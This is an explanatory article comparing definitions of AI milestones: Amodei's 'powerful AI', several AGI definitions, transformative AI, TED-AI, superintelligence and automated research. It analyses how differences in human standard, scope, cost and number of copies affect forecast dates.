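# Powerful AI compared with AGI, transformative AI and automated science

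## What a milestone definition has to specify

Forecasters of artificial intelligence usually describe a milestone, meaning a named level of AI, and estimate when it will arrive. The estimate is often a median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50 percent chance of having arrived. Most of these milestones belong to one of four families. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, used the name powerful AI in 2024 for AI that is better than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many competing definitions, most of them some version of AI that matches or beats humans across most tasks or jobs. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by whatever means. Automated science means AI that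 can carry on research without people, either across science and technology or only in AI research.

People often compare forecast dates that don't all refer to the same event. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in his yearly State of AI Report. A few months earlier, a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) had put AGI at 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defined AGI for the panel as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The 2047 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist considered 80 percent likely. Benaich's report grades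 its own predictions every year, but it gave no definition of AGI for this one, as Lee (2026) complained in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

So Benaich and the superforecasters may have different events in mind. They may also disagree about how fast AI is moving, and there is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' later date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. But because only one of the two forecasts defines its milestone, nobody can tell how much of the twenty-year gap comes from different definitions and how much from different views of the pace of progress.

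In 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that if a forecaster expects the milestone within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Suppose a harder milestone arrives three years after an easier one. A forecaster who expects the easier one in 30 years will expect the harder one in 33, so it hardly matters which one "AGI" refers to. But a forecaster who expects the easier one in eighteen months will expect the harder one in four and a half years, which is three times as far off.

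Helen Toner, a policy researcher, describes the same change by comparing AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. From far away, it was enough to point at the cloud. Today's systems are inside it, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'. If AI had improved evenly, as a child does on the way to adulthood, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, but its progress has been very uneven. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other serious people still put it a decade or more away.

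Some forecasters date several milestones separately. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is mid 2028 and Eli Lifland's is mid 2030. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. They make a separate forecast for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) instead charts more than a dozen forecasts, including Amodei's, under a single definition of AGI, and describes this as "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters.

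### Six dimensions of comparison

Definitions can differ in what they measure. A forecaster can date what AI is able to do, what people use it for, or what happens to the world as a result. For the washing machine, these would be the dates when a machine could first get a load of clothes clean, when most households owned one, and when the hours of weekly scrubbing disappeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and told them to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* makes a similar distinction for one researcher's own work. It forecasts when AI will complete particular tasks well enough for the results to be worth using, and warns readers not to conclude that the job will be gone by early 2029.

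A milestone definition also has to specify which humans the AI must match or beat, because a system that outperforms the average person may still fall far short of the best. The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) set the bar at the median person paid to do the task. The Forecasting Research Institute set it at the 90th percentile, TED-AI sets it at the top experts, and Amodei chose Nobel laureates. A careful definition also gives a date for the human standard, because workers with AI tools keep getting better at their jobs. The 2019 survey compared machines with workers of 2019, while the institute compared them with workers of 2025.

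A definition that compares AI with humans also has to specify how well the humans know the work. METR rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long human professionals take. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that those professionals are new to the code. Someone who worked on it every day might need much less time, perhaps a tenth in some cases, which would make the same AI look much less impressive.

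The range of tasks may be the part of a definition that readers most often fill in for themselves. Some definitions cover science, some cover remote work (anything a person could do entirely through a computer), and some cover all work, including physical work. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm managed by an AI system called Mona. Mona hired the staff, found an electricity supplier and orders the food, all of which is remote work, while two human baristas make the coffee. AI could fully meet a remote-work definition even if people still made the coffee in every café. It is not close to doing so in this one. Mona once ordered 120 eggs although the café cannot cook eggs, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. More broadly, Wiblin observes that AI does far better on clean tasks, where a computer can check the answer, than on messy ones like running a business. Remote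 work includes both kinds, so AI may meet a definition that covers "most" remote tasks long before it meets one that covers all of them, if the remaining tasks are the messy ones.

A milestone definition has to specify how many copies of a system can run at once, and how fast, as well as how capable the system is. Otherwise, it could describe either one brilliant system or a whole workforce. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to address this when it tried to make Amodei's milestone testable. It interprets powerful AI as able to take over nearly all the remote research work of any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields, though there might not be enough computing power to do this for all of them at once. It roughly guesses that there would be enough copies to automate more than a quarter of the white-collar work in America that people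 can do remotely, if their owners used them for that.

A definition also has to specify how much the AI may cost, because that limit decides whether a task counts when AI can do it only with a great deal of computation. Grace and colleagues required machines to do the work "better and more cheaply" than people, which rules out an AI system that costs even slightly more than the worker. The Forecasting Research Institute allows five times the human cost. This difference may not matter for software at present. Wiblin cites an analysis of METR's tasks that put the cost of AI at about 3 percent of the cost of a human. At that rate, a company could let the AI think roughly 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person, and more than 150 times as long before it reached the institute's limit. But extra thinking brings diminishing returns, and this is one benchmark of software tasks, so the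 margin may be smaller in other work.

The last dimension is whether humans may still assist. Cotra's discussion of it is the most careful, and it explains where her doubling and tripling comes from. Imagine removing all the people from some line of work and seeing what happens to output. In farming, output falls by 100 percent. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but without farmers they sit in the shed. In chess, removing the human from a human-computer team costs nothing, since the human's best policy is to defer to the computer on every move. Between these extremes Cotra marks three points:

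- Adequacy: without people, the machines can still produce something, however slowly.
- Parity: removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would.
- Supremacy: removing the people would increase output.

She defines full automation of AI research as a point slightly beyond parity, when the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent, a threshold she calls "pretty arbitrary". She guesses that AI will reach adequacy at AI research within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more. So by her guesses, "AI that does AI research without people" could be about two years away or about five, depending on which milestone the phrase refers to.

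### Strict and conditional implication

Once two definitions are specific enough, we can ask whether reaching one milestone means reaching the other. Sometimes the answer follows from logic alone. An AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile accountant at every part of accounting also outperforms the median accountant at every part of accounting. This is strict implication, meaning that nothing could meet the first definition without meeting the second. If A and B are the sets of possible situations that satisfy the first and second definitions, then A ⊆ B.

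One milestone conditionally implies another when the implication holds only under a further assumption about the world. For example, an AI system that can do the whole of an accountant's job (A) will put accountants out of work (B) only if firms buy it and the law accepts accounts that no human has signed. If K is that further assumption, then A and K together imply B (A ∩ K ⊆ B), but A alone does not. Anyone who infers "AI will be doing this by 2030" from "AI will be able to do this by 2030" is relying on some such assumption, usually without stating it.

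The six dimensions give a quick way to check whether one definition implies another. If one is at least as demanding as the other on all six, it implies the other. If it is stricter on one dimension and looser on another, which is common, then in general neither implies the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI sets a higher human standard than the 2019 survey's "human-level machine intelligence" and also caps the cost. But it leaves out physical work, while the survey's definition covers more than 90 percent of the tasks in a large American database of occupations, many of them physical. A highly capable system with no robots could meet the institute's definition and not the survey's. Mediocre robots and office software could together do the reverse, so the definitions alone don't determine which milestone would come first.

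Forecasters do not always respect these relations. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the occupation milestone cannot come later. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116.

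Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. Respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. They may also have read the occupations question as asking about adoption, despite instructions not to. In either case, they would have filled in one of the six dimensions themselves. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, since respondents had just thought about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs before estimating when all occupations would be automated.

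Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. In the same survey, respondents who named the year by which the task milestone would have a 50 percent chance of being reached put it 17 years away. Others, who were given the same definition but gave probabilities for fixed years, put it 34 years away.

With conditional implication, the disagreement is about K. In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone: a population of AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots it needs, that could keep copying itself if every human died. AI that was only *able* to do all the necessary work would not qualify, because people might still be maintaining the power plants when they died. Cotra expects the gap between being able to do the work and doing it to close quickly, because she thinks AI companies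 and chipmakers would race to automate their own operations. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

That is a claim about how companies behave, and someone can reject it while accepting Cotra's definition. Even with the milestone fixed, the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with her about the date. She thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while he thinks it might never happen. In a joint interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they argue over humanoid robots, profit incentives and the know-how that workers never write down.

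## Powerful AI as many fast copies of a system better than top scientists

Amodei defined powerful AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mostly about the good AI could do, such as curing diseases, improving mental health and reducing poverty. Amodei guesses how much of this could happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so he needed to define what counts as its arrival. He listed six properties, which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected a system much like today's large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but he allowed for a different design or several models working together.

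He avoided the term AGI because, as he says in a footnote, he finds it imprecise and loaded with science-fiction "baggage" and hype. The footnote offers two replacements, "powerful AI" and "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". The longer name is more informative because it includes a field and a human standard, but it understates the definition, which also covers writing novels and sets its standard well above the ordinary expert. Neither name conveys the millions of copies in the definition. The older terms are still used for the same idea. Arena Magazine told readers that others might call it AGI or even artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, and Redwood Research put "AGI" in the title of its analysis.

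### The six clauses

The best-known clause requires the system to be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", and Amodei lists biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He uses intelligence to mean a general ability to solve problems, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. The bar is less exact than it sounds because there is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering, so the reader has to imagine who the laureate would be in those fields. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult codebases from scratch. These don't make the bar exact either, since research mathematicians prove new theorems all the time and most of them will never win a major prize. Without this clause, a million fast office workers of ordinary ability would count as powerful AI. They might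 change the economy a great deal, but there would be no particular reason to expect new medicines from them.

Amodei also requires every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. The system can use these to order materials, take directions from people, give them directions and run experiments remotely. A system that could only exchange written messages would still be very valuable in mathematics, where a message can contain a whole proof. It would be less valuable in engineering, where somebody would have to build the design, test it and report the results.

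The system must also work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when needed. A system that lacked only this ability would be an oracle, which answers each question and then waits for the next one, and it would waste most of its speed waiting. At 10 to 100 times human speed, an answer that would take an expert an hour arrives in 36 seconds to six minutes, but then a person has to read it and think of what to ask next. Keeping a million copies busy this way would take an enormous staff.

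Amodei does not specify whose weeks he means. If a task takes a person a week (40 hours), a system at these speeds finishes it in 24 minutes to four hours. If the system itself has to work for a week, day and night, it does 1,680 to 16,800 hours of human work, or about ten months to eight years of a full-time job. Amodei probably means a human week, since he compares the system to an employee. METR also measures tasks in human time. Anyone who tests a system against this clause still has to choose one reading, and the choice changes the difficulty of the test by a factor of at least 42.

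The system doesn't need a body, but it must be able to control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei adds that it could in theory design robots for itself. Requiring a body would make the milestone depend on progress in robotics. Without the equipment requirement, a system that could only do theory would also qualify, though this would matter less than it seems, because the interfaces already allow the system to direct people. Later in the essay, Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that either controls lab robots or tells humans which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students. By his definition, AI can therefore do biology even when humans carry out all the physical lab work.

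The definition also requires that the computing resources used to train the model be enough to run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software slows it down. Without this requirement, the definition would include a single system that is better than any Nobel laureate but takes ten years to solve a problem that would take a person ten years. Such a system would add about as much to the world's research as one more extremely good scientist.

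Because the definition ties the number of copies to the training hardware, a more efficient training method could disqualify an equally capable model. If a company learned to train the same model on a hundredth of the machines, those machines might run only tens of thousands of copies, too few to meet the definition read literally. Amodei presumably did not intend this, and seems to have used the training cluster as a rough guide to how much hardware a company would own.

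Finally, the copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or all together, "in the same way humans would collaborate", perhaps with groups of them tuned for particular jobs. Because they can do both, a million copies could work on many separate problems at once or combine on a large project such as designing an aircraft. Amodei requires them to collaborate only in the way that people do, a modest standard compared with what he requires of each copy.

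### How high the bar is

How hard it is to reach powerful AI depends on which part of Amodei's definition is used. The clause about intelligence covers "most" relevant fields, so the system may be weaker than a laureate in a few. But the clause about interfaces requires it to do all the listed remote tasks, including making videos, with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". A system that beats every laureate at biology, mathematics and programming but makes videos like a decent amateur would meet only the first standard. Because AI progress is so uneven, years could pass between the first system that meets the looser standard and the first that meets the stricter one. The looser reading fits the rest of the essay better, since nothing in Amodei's account of curing diseases depends on making the world's best videos. Redwood Research also questions whether he was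 describing the lowest level of AI that would count or a typical example from somewhere higher up.

In March 2025 the company gave the US government a shorter version in a submission on AI policy. Anthropic (2025) required intellectual capabilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, so equalling them is enough. It dropped writing from the list of fields and removed the sentence about the most capable humans in the world. More importantly, this version has only four properties: intelligence, interfaces, long autonomous work and control of physical equipment. It doesn't mention the number of copies, their speed or how they work together.

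The slow single genius therefore qualifies under the 2025 version, even though the submission keeps the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which describes many. Anthropic listed the same four properties in its public summary, so the omission was not a slip in one document. Both texts refer the reader to Amodei's essay, so the company most likely meant to shorten the definition for officials, not change it. But a forecast that uses the short version is easier to fulfil than one that uses the original, and critics and defenders of Anthropic could each pick the wording that suits them.

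Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the risks of AI, repeats all six clauses almost word for word and adds a thought experiment. In it, a literal country of geniuses appears in about 2027, with 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. Statesmen are a new addition, and it is hard to imagine a test that would show AI to be better than the best of them. Amodei writes that AI can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and, in the same sentence, that this country could take ten cognitive actions for each of ours. The definition a few paragraphs earlier gives a speed of 10 to 100 times that of humans. Perhaps "hundreds" is the raw speed of the machines and ten is a cautious figure for the whole country after delays, but he does not explain the difference.

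Amodei offered the 50 million as an illustration ("Imagine, say") and warned that the analogy was not perfect. His essay describes only one such country, and it is imaginary. The next day, the Fortune article *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had a headline without these qualifications, in which every AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

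In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei still used the term "Powerful AI" and wrote of the country of geniuses. When he discussed its economic effects, he imagined AI that does "most cognitive tasks far better than humans", which is closer to the looser standard of 2024 than to a country of 50 million people more capable than any statesman.

### The arithmetic of copies and speed

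If N copies each work s times as fast as a person for the same hours, together they do as much work as N × s people. One million copies therefore match the working pace of 10 million people at 10 times human speed, and of 100 million people at 100 times human speed. A copy that runs for all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour week, which raises the range to between 42 million and 420 million people.

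Whether the January 2026 figure of 50 million fits this range depends on whether Amodei had already included speed in it. Five million copies working at ten times human speed equal 50 million people. But he describes a country of 50 million geniuses who each work faster than we do. If they take ten actions for each of ours, they equal 500 million people. At 200 times our speed, the least that "hundreds" could mean, they equal 10 billion, more than the world's population.

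The number of human researchers is much smaller. *How many people in the world do research and development?* cites a UNESCO figure of 7.8 million full-time equivalents in 2013 and describes it as an undercount because the data came from so few countries. The number of scientists grew by 13.7 percent between 2014 and 2018, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021). If that growth rate has continued, there are about 12 million today. A million copies working office hours would nearly double this workforce at the bottom of Amodei's speed range and multiply it by about nine at the top. Every copy would also be better than a Nobel laureate, while a few hundred of today's 12 million researchers are laureates.

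In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could support on the tasks that AI could already do. It put the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word), and divided this by the number of tokens in a person's working day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses the equivalent of 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what takes a person eight hours, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It also found that dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain gives only about 100,000.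 These estimates are too uncertain to settle much about whether millions of copies are realistic, and because the 7 million are human equivalents, they should be compared with 10 to 100 million rather than one million.

However, the capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. That estimate covers the whole industry, while Amodei's clause is about the resources behind one model, and a model better than Nobel laureates may need far more computation per copy than today's models do. Even so, running millions of copies looks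 like one of the easier parts of the definition to satisfy.

The speed estimate is less well supported. Amodei based it on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. But research is mostly thinking. If a page has 500 words, a system that writes one in 20 seconds produces 1,500 words a minute, only about four times the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI uses for human thought. GPT-5 also used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At the writing speed of 2024, producing those tokens one after another would have taken between 50 minutes and more than eight hours. Faster chips and more efficient models change these numbers. But AI can write far faster than a person without finishing the task any sooner, so a test of the speed clause should time whole tasks.

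Even with the right value for s, the product N × s wrongly treats copies and speed as interchangeable. One million copies at 100 times human speed and 100 million copies at human speed both equal 100 million people. But if a problem would take one mathematician ten years and every step depends on the one before, one of the fast copies could finish it in about five weeks. The slow copies would need ten years, though they could work on 100 million such problems at once.

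Extra speed also stops helping once something outside the computer limits the pace of the work. A biology project might have ten rounds of experiments, each taking a week of thought and four weeks of growing cells, and each planned from the results of the last. A human team would need 50 weeks. A system that thinks 100 times as fast would need just over 40. A million copies of it, working at the pace of 100 million people, would take just as long, so the project would still finish only about 20 percent sooner. Amodei's definition allows for delays from the physical world. He also thinks that many of the most important discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, in which case a large workforce could pursue them at the same time.

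But even there, adding researchers may not speed up research proportionally. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with the production of ordinary goods. A manufacturer that doubles every input can at least make twice as many of the same goods. If two research teams do the same work, however, the duplicate is mostly worthless, because the world needs only one copy of a blueprint. Copies of a single model seem especially likely to have the same ideas, unless someone carefully divides the work among them. Amodei's specially tuned groups might help, but he doesn't say how different they would be from each other.

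### Cost, adoption and economic effect

Amodei sets no limit on what powerful AI may cost. Elsewhere in the 2024 essay he considers AI that does everything better than humans but remains expensive at some tasks, and he thinks the human economy may still make sense for a little while after the country of geniuses arrives. The clause about copies limits the cost indirectly. If a cluster costs $10 billion a year and runs a million copies, each copy costs $10,000 a year, and at ten times human speed it does a person's yearly work for $1,000. The cluster would have to cost $3 trillion a year before that work became as expensive as a scientist on $300,000. Anthropic's 2025 version has no clause about copies, so even a system that cost a billion dollars per theorem could satisfy it.

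The resources used to train the system have to be able to run millions of copies of it, but nobody has to actually use the system. If a company finished such a model and withheld it for a year of safety tests, powerful AI would have arrived at the start of that year, and people outside the company might not know.

The definition also doesn't require any particular economic growth, effect on jobs or scientific result. In January 2026 Amodei thought that AI more capable than everyone might be one or two years away, but he gave the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs one to five years, because many of the effects on society may take a few years longer than the technology. His 2024 essay places the cures and growth it describes in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. A forecaster who waits for a cure for cancer before announcing powerful AI could therefore be years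 late by Amodei's definition.

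## AGI as matching humans across tasks and jobs

Amodei avoided the term AGI, but most forecasters still use it, for several different milestones. Mark Gubrud introduced it in a 1997 paper for AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001. Legg described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) points out that this leaves open which tasks and which people.

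Most later definitions require task parity, meaning that AI must do each of a broad range of tasks at least as well as a stated human standard. The best-known is in OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter doesn't specify which humans, or whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. If remote workers earned 60 percent of all wages but worked only 40 percent of all hours, an AI system that outperformed people at all remote work and nothing else would be AGI by wages but not by hours.

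The Charter also doesn't mention physical work. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but that is weak evidence. The Charter also doesn't specify which year's work counts. If AI takes over half of today's jobs and people move into new ones, the valuable work of 2035 may be largely things AI still does badly, and the milestone would keep moving further away. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a description that doesn't mention work.

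### Every task and every occupation

The surveys of AI researchers use a much stricter wording. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same words. Full automation of labor applies the same test to occupations. It arrives when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody has built them yet.

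Both definitions include physical work. Software that outperformed every lawyer and programmer would not meet either definition if plumbers were still better at fixing pipes. The surveys' only exception is for work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The scope of this exception is unclear. Some parents would pay more for a human nanny than for a better robot, and respondents have to decide whether the exception covers childcare or the robot just isn't good enough yet.

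The word "every" also makes the date depend on whichever task is hardest to automate. If machines could do everything except tune pianos, high-level machine intelligence would not have arrived. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* avoided this problem by referring to "every or almost every task" that people can currently do.

High-level machine intelligence doesn't require any single machine to be general. Ten thousand specialised machines, one for welding, one for translating contracts and so on, would satisfy the definition if together they covered every task. This may not matter much in practice, since building a general system is probably cheaper. But anyone who treats the survey forecasts as forecasts of AGI is assuming that high-level machine intelligence will come from a general system.

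### Which humans the AI has to match

Morris and colleagues set out to replace the single threshold with a scale. They rate a system by its performance and by its generality, which is either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). Performance has five levels above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
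- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

A general system gets the highest level that it reaches on most tasks. For example, a system might perform at the 99th percentile on 40 percent of tasks, at the 60th on another 30 percent and at the 20th on the rest. It would be Competent AGI because it reaches the 50th percentile on 70 percent of tasks, but not Virtuoso AGI, because it reaches the 99th on only 40 percent. The system has to be able to do the tasks, but it doesn't have to be deployed. Morris and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition on this point, because a system that the law kept out of use would produce no economic value.

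"Levels of AGI" considers Competent AGI (50th percentile) the best match for many existing definitions, but places OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at Virtuoso (99th percentile). That placement depends on how one reads the word "humans" in OpenAI's Charter. A system that beats the median worker at most jobs also "outperforms humans" in the ordinary sense, which would make OpenAI's AGI roughly Competent.

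Even the Competent level is higher than it sounds, because the comparison includes only adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, they would compare its tax advice with that of tax advisers and its radiology with that of radiologists. No human is as good as the median professional at most cognitive tasks, so a system at this level would have the skills of a large and varied workforce. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, adopts this level but describes such a system as "roughly as intelligent as a single human", though it acknowledges that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

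In a later Google DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues choose a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most of these adults know nothing about radiology, so their median would be a very low bar for a radiologist's work. But Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition, rather than testing professional work directly. They would report the percentage of people that a system beats at each faculty. Even if a system scored above the 99th percentile in all ten, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

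According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues' scale for recognising only narrow and general systems. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose several degrees of generality, one of which requires mastery of most domains of human cognitive work. These degrees would help classify a system that did a third of all cognitive work extremely well, which is hardly narrow but does not cover "most tasks".

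The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly abandons the term AGI, keeping it only as a loose name for a group of milestones. The milestone closest to what others call AGI is TED-AI, which must match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make this testable, the forecasters imagine dropping the system into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't need enough computing power to do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10 percent of them with half of the country's AI hardware.

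The AI Futures Project has a stronger milestone, artificial superintelligence. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If the best human is *h* standard deviations above the median, superintelligence is at *h* + 2*h* = 3*h*. If the best human is one in a million, *h* is about 4.75, which puts superintelligence at about 14.25. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 10⁴⁵ would be that good. No real population would include such a person, so a tester would have to extrapolate far beyond observed human ability.

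Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with organisations, not individuals. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could match the superintelligence by building one themselves to solve the problem. A single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, so it resembles Amodei's country of geniuses more closely than most versions of AGI do.

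### Scoring abilities instead of work

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, sets the bar for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They specify one such adult rather than the combined knowledge and skills of all of them, and they measure mental abilities rather than valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate name, Replacement AI, for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people.

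Hendrycks and colleagues base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains. They define ten domains from the rest, each worth 10 points, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

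| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain combines several abilities. In long-term memory retrieval, a system can earn six points for producing ideas and words fluently and four for not making things up. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. GPT-5 got four of the six points for fluency and none for accuracy.

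These are still the latest scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, whose website listed no newer model in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November, also relied on them. The latest total is for a model released in August 2025, so it is weak evidence of how close AI is to 100 percent now.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every domain the same weight. A system that scored 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage would earn nine points for its speed, but he doubts that a system unable to retain new information can be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the related objection that an average can hide a complete lack of ability in one domain behind great strength in another. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system with an overall score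 of 90 percent could still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the scores for every domain.

The objection is strong against using the total to measure progress, but weaker against the definition itself. A score of 100 percent requires full marks in every domain, so strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another. With a threshold of 95 percent, a system with no long-term memory storage would still fail, because it could score at most 90. But a system with half marks for memory storage and full marks for everything else would score 95 and pass.

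### How the definitions compare

| Milestone | Human standard | Range | Share required | Limit on cost or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI) | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | Most | None |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | All tasks, including physical ones | Every task | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | All occupations, including physical ones | Every occupation | Cheaper than people |
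| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult | Non-physical tasks | Most | None |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | One well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | All ten | None |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Top experts | Cognitive tasks, tested on remote jobs | 95 percent of jobs | Any 10 percent of those jobs on half of US AI hardware |
| Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Far above the best human | Cognitive tasks, tested on remote jobs | 95 percent of jobs | None stated separately |

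The definitions differ so much that a system could easily meet one and fail another. An AI tutor that knows what a well-educated adult knows and remembers every lesson might score 100 percent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It could still be useless as a tax adviser, because few well-educated adults can do that job. Conversely, a system that matched the median professional at most cognitive tasks but couldn't follow a rhythm would fall short of 100 percent, because Hendrycks and colleagues give a point for rhythm.

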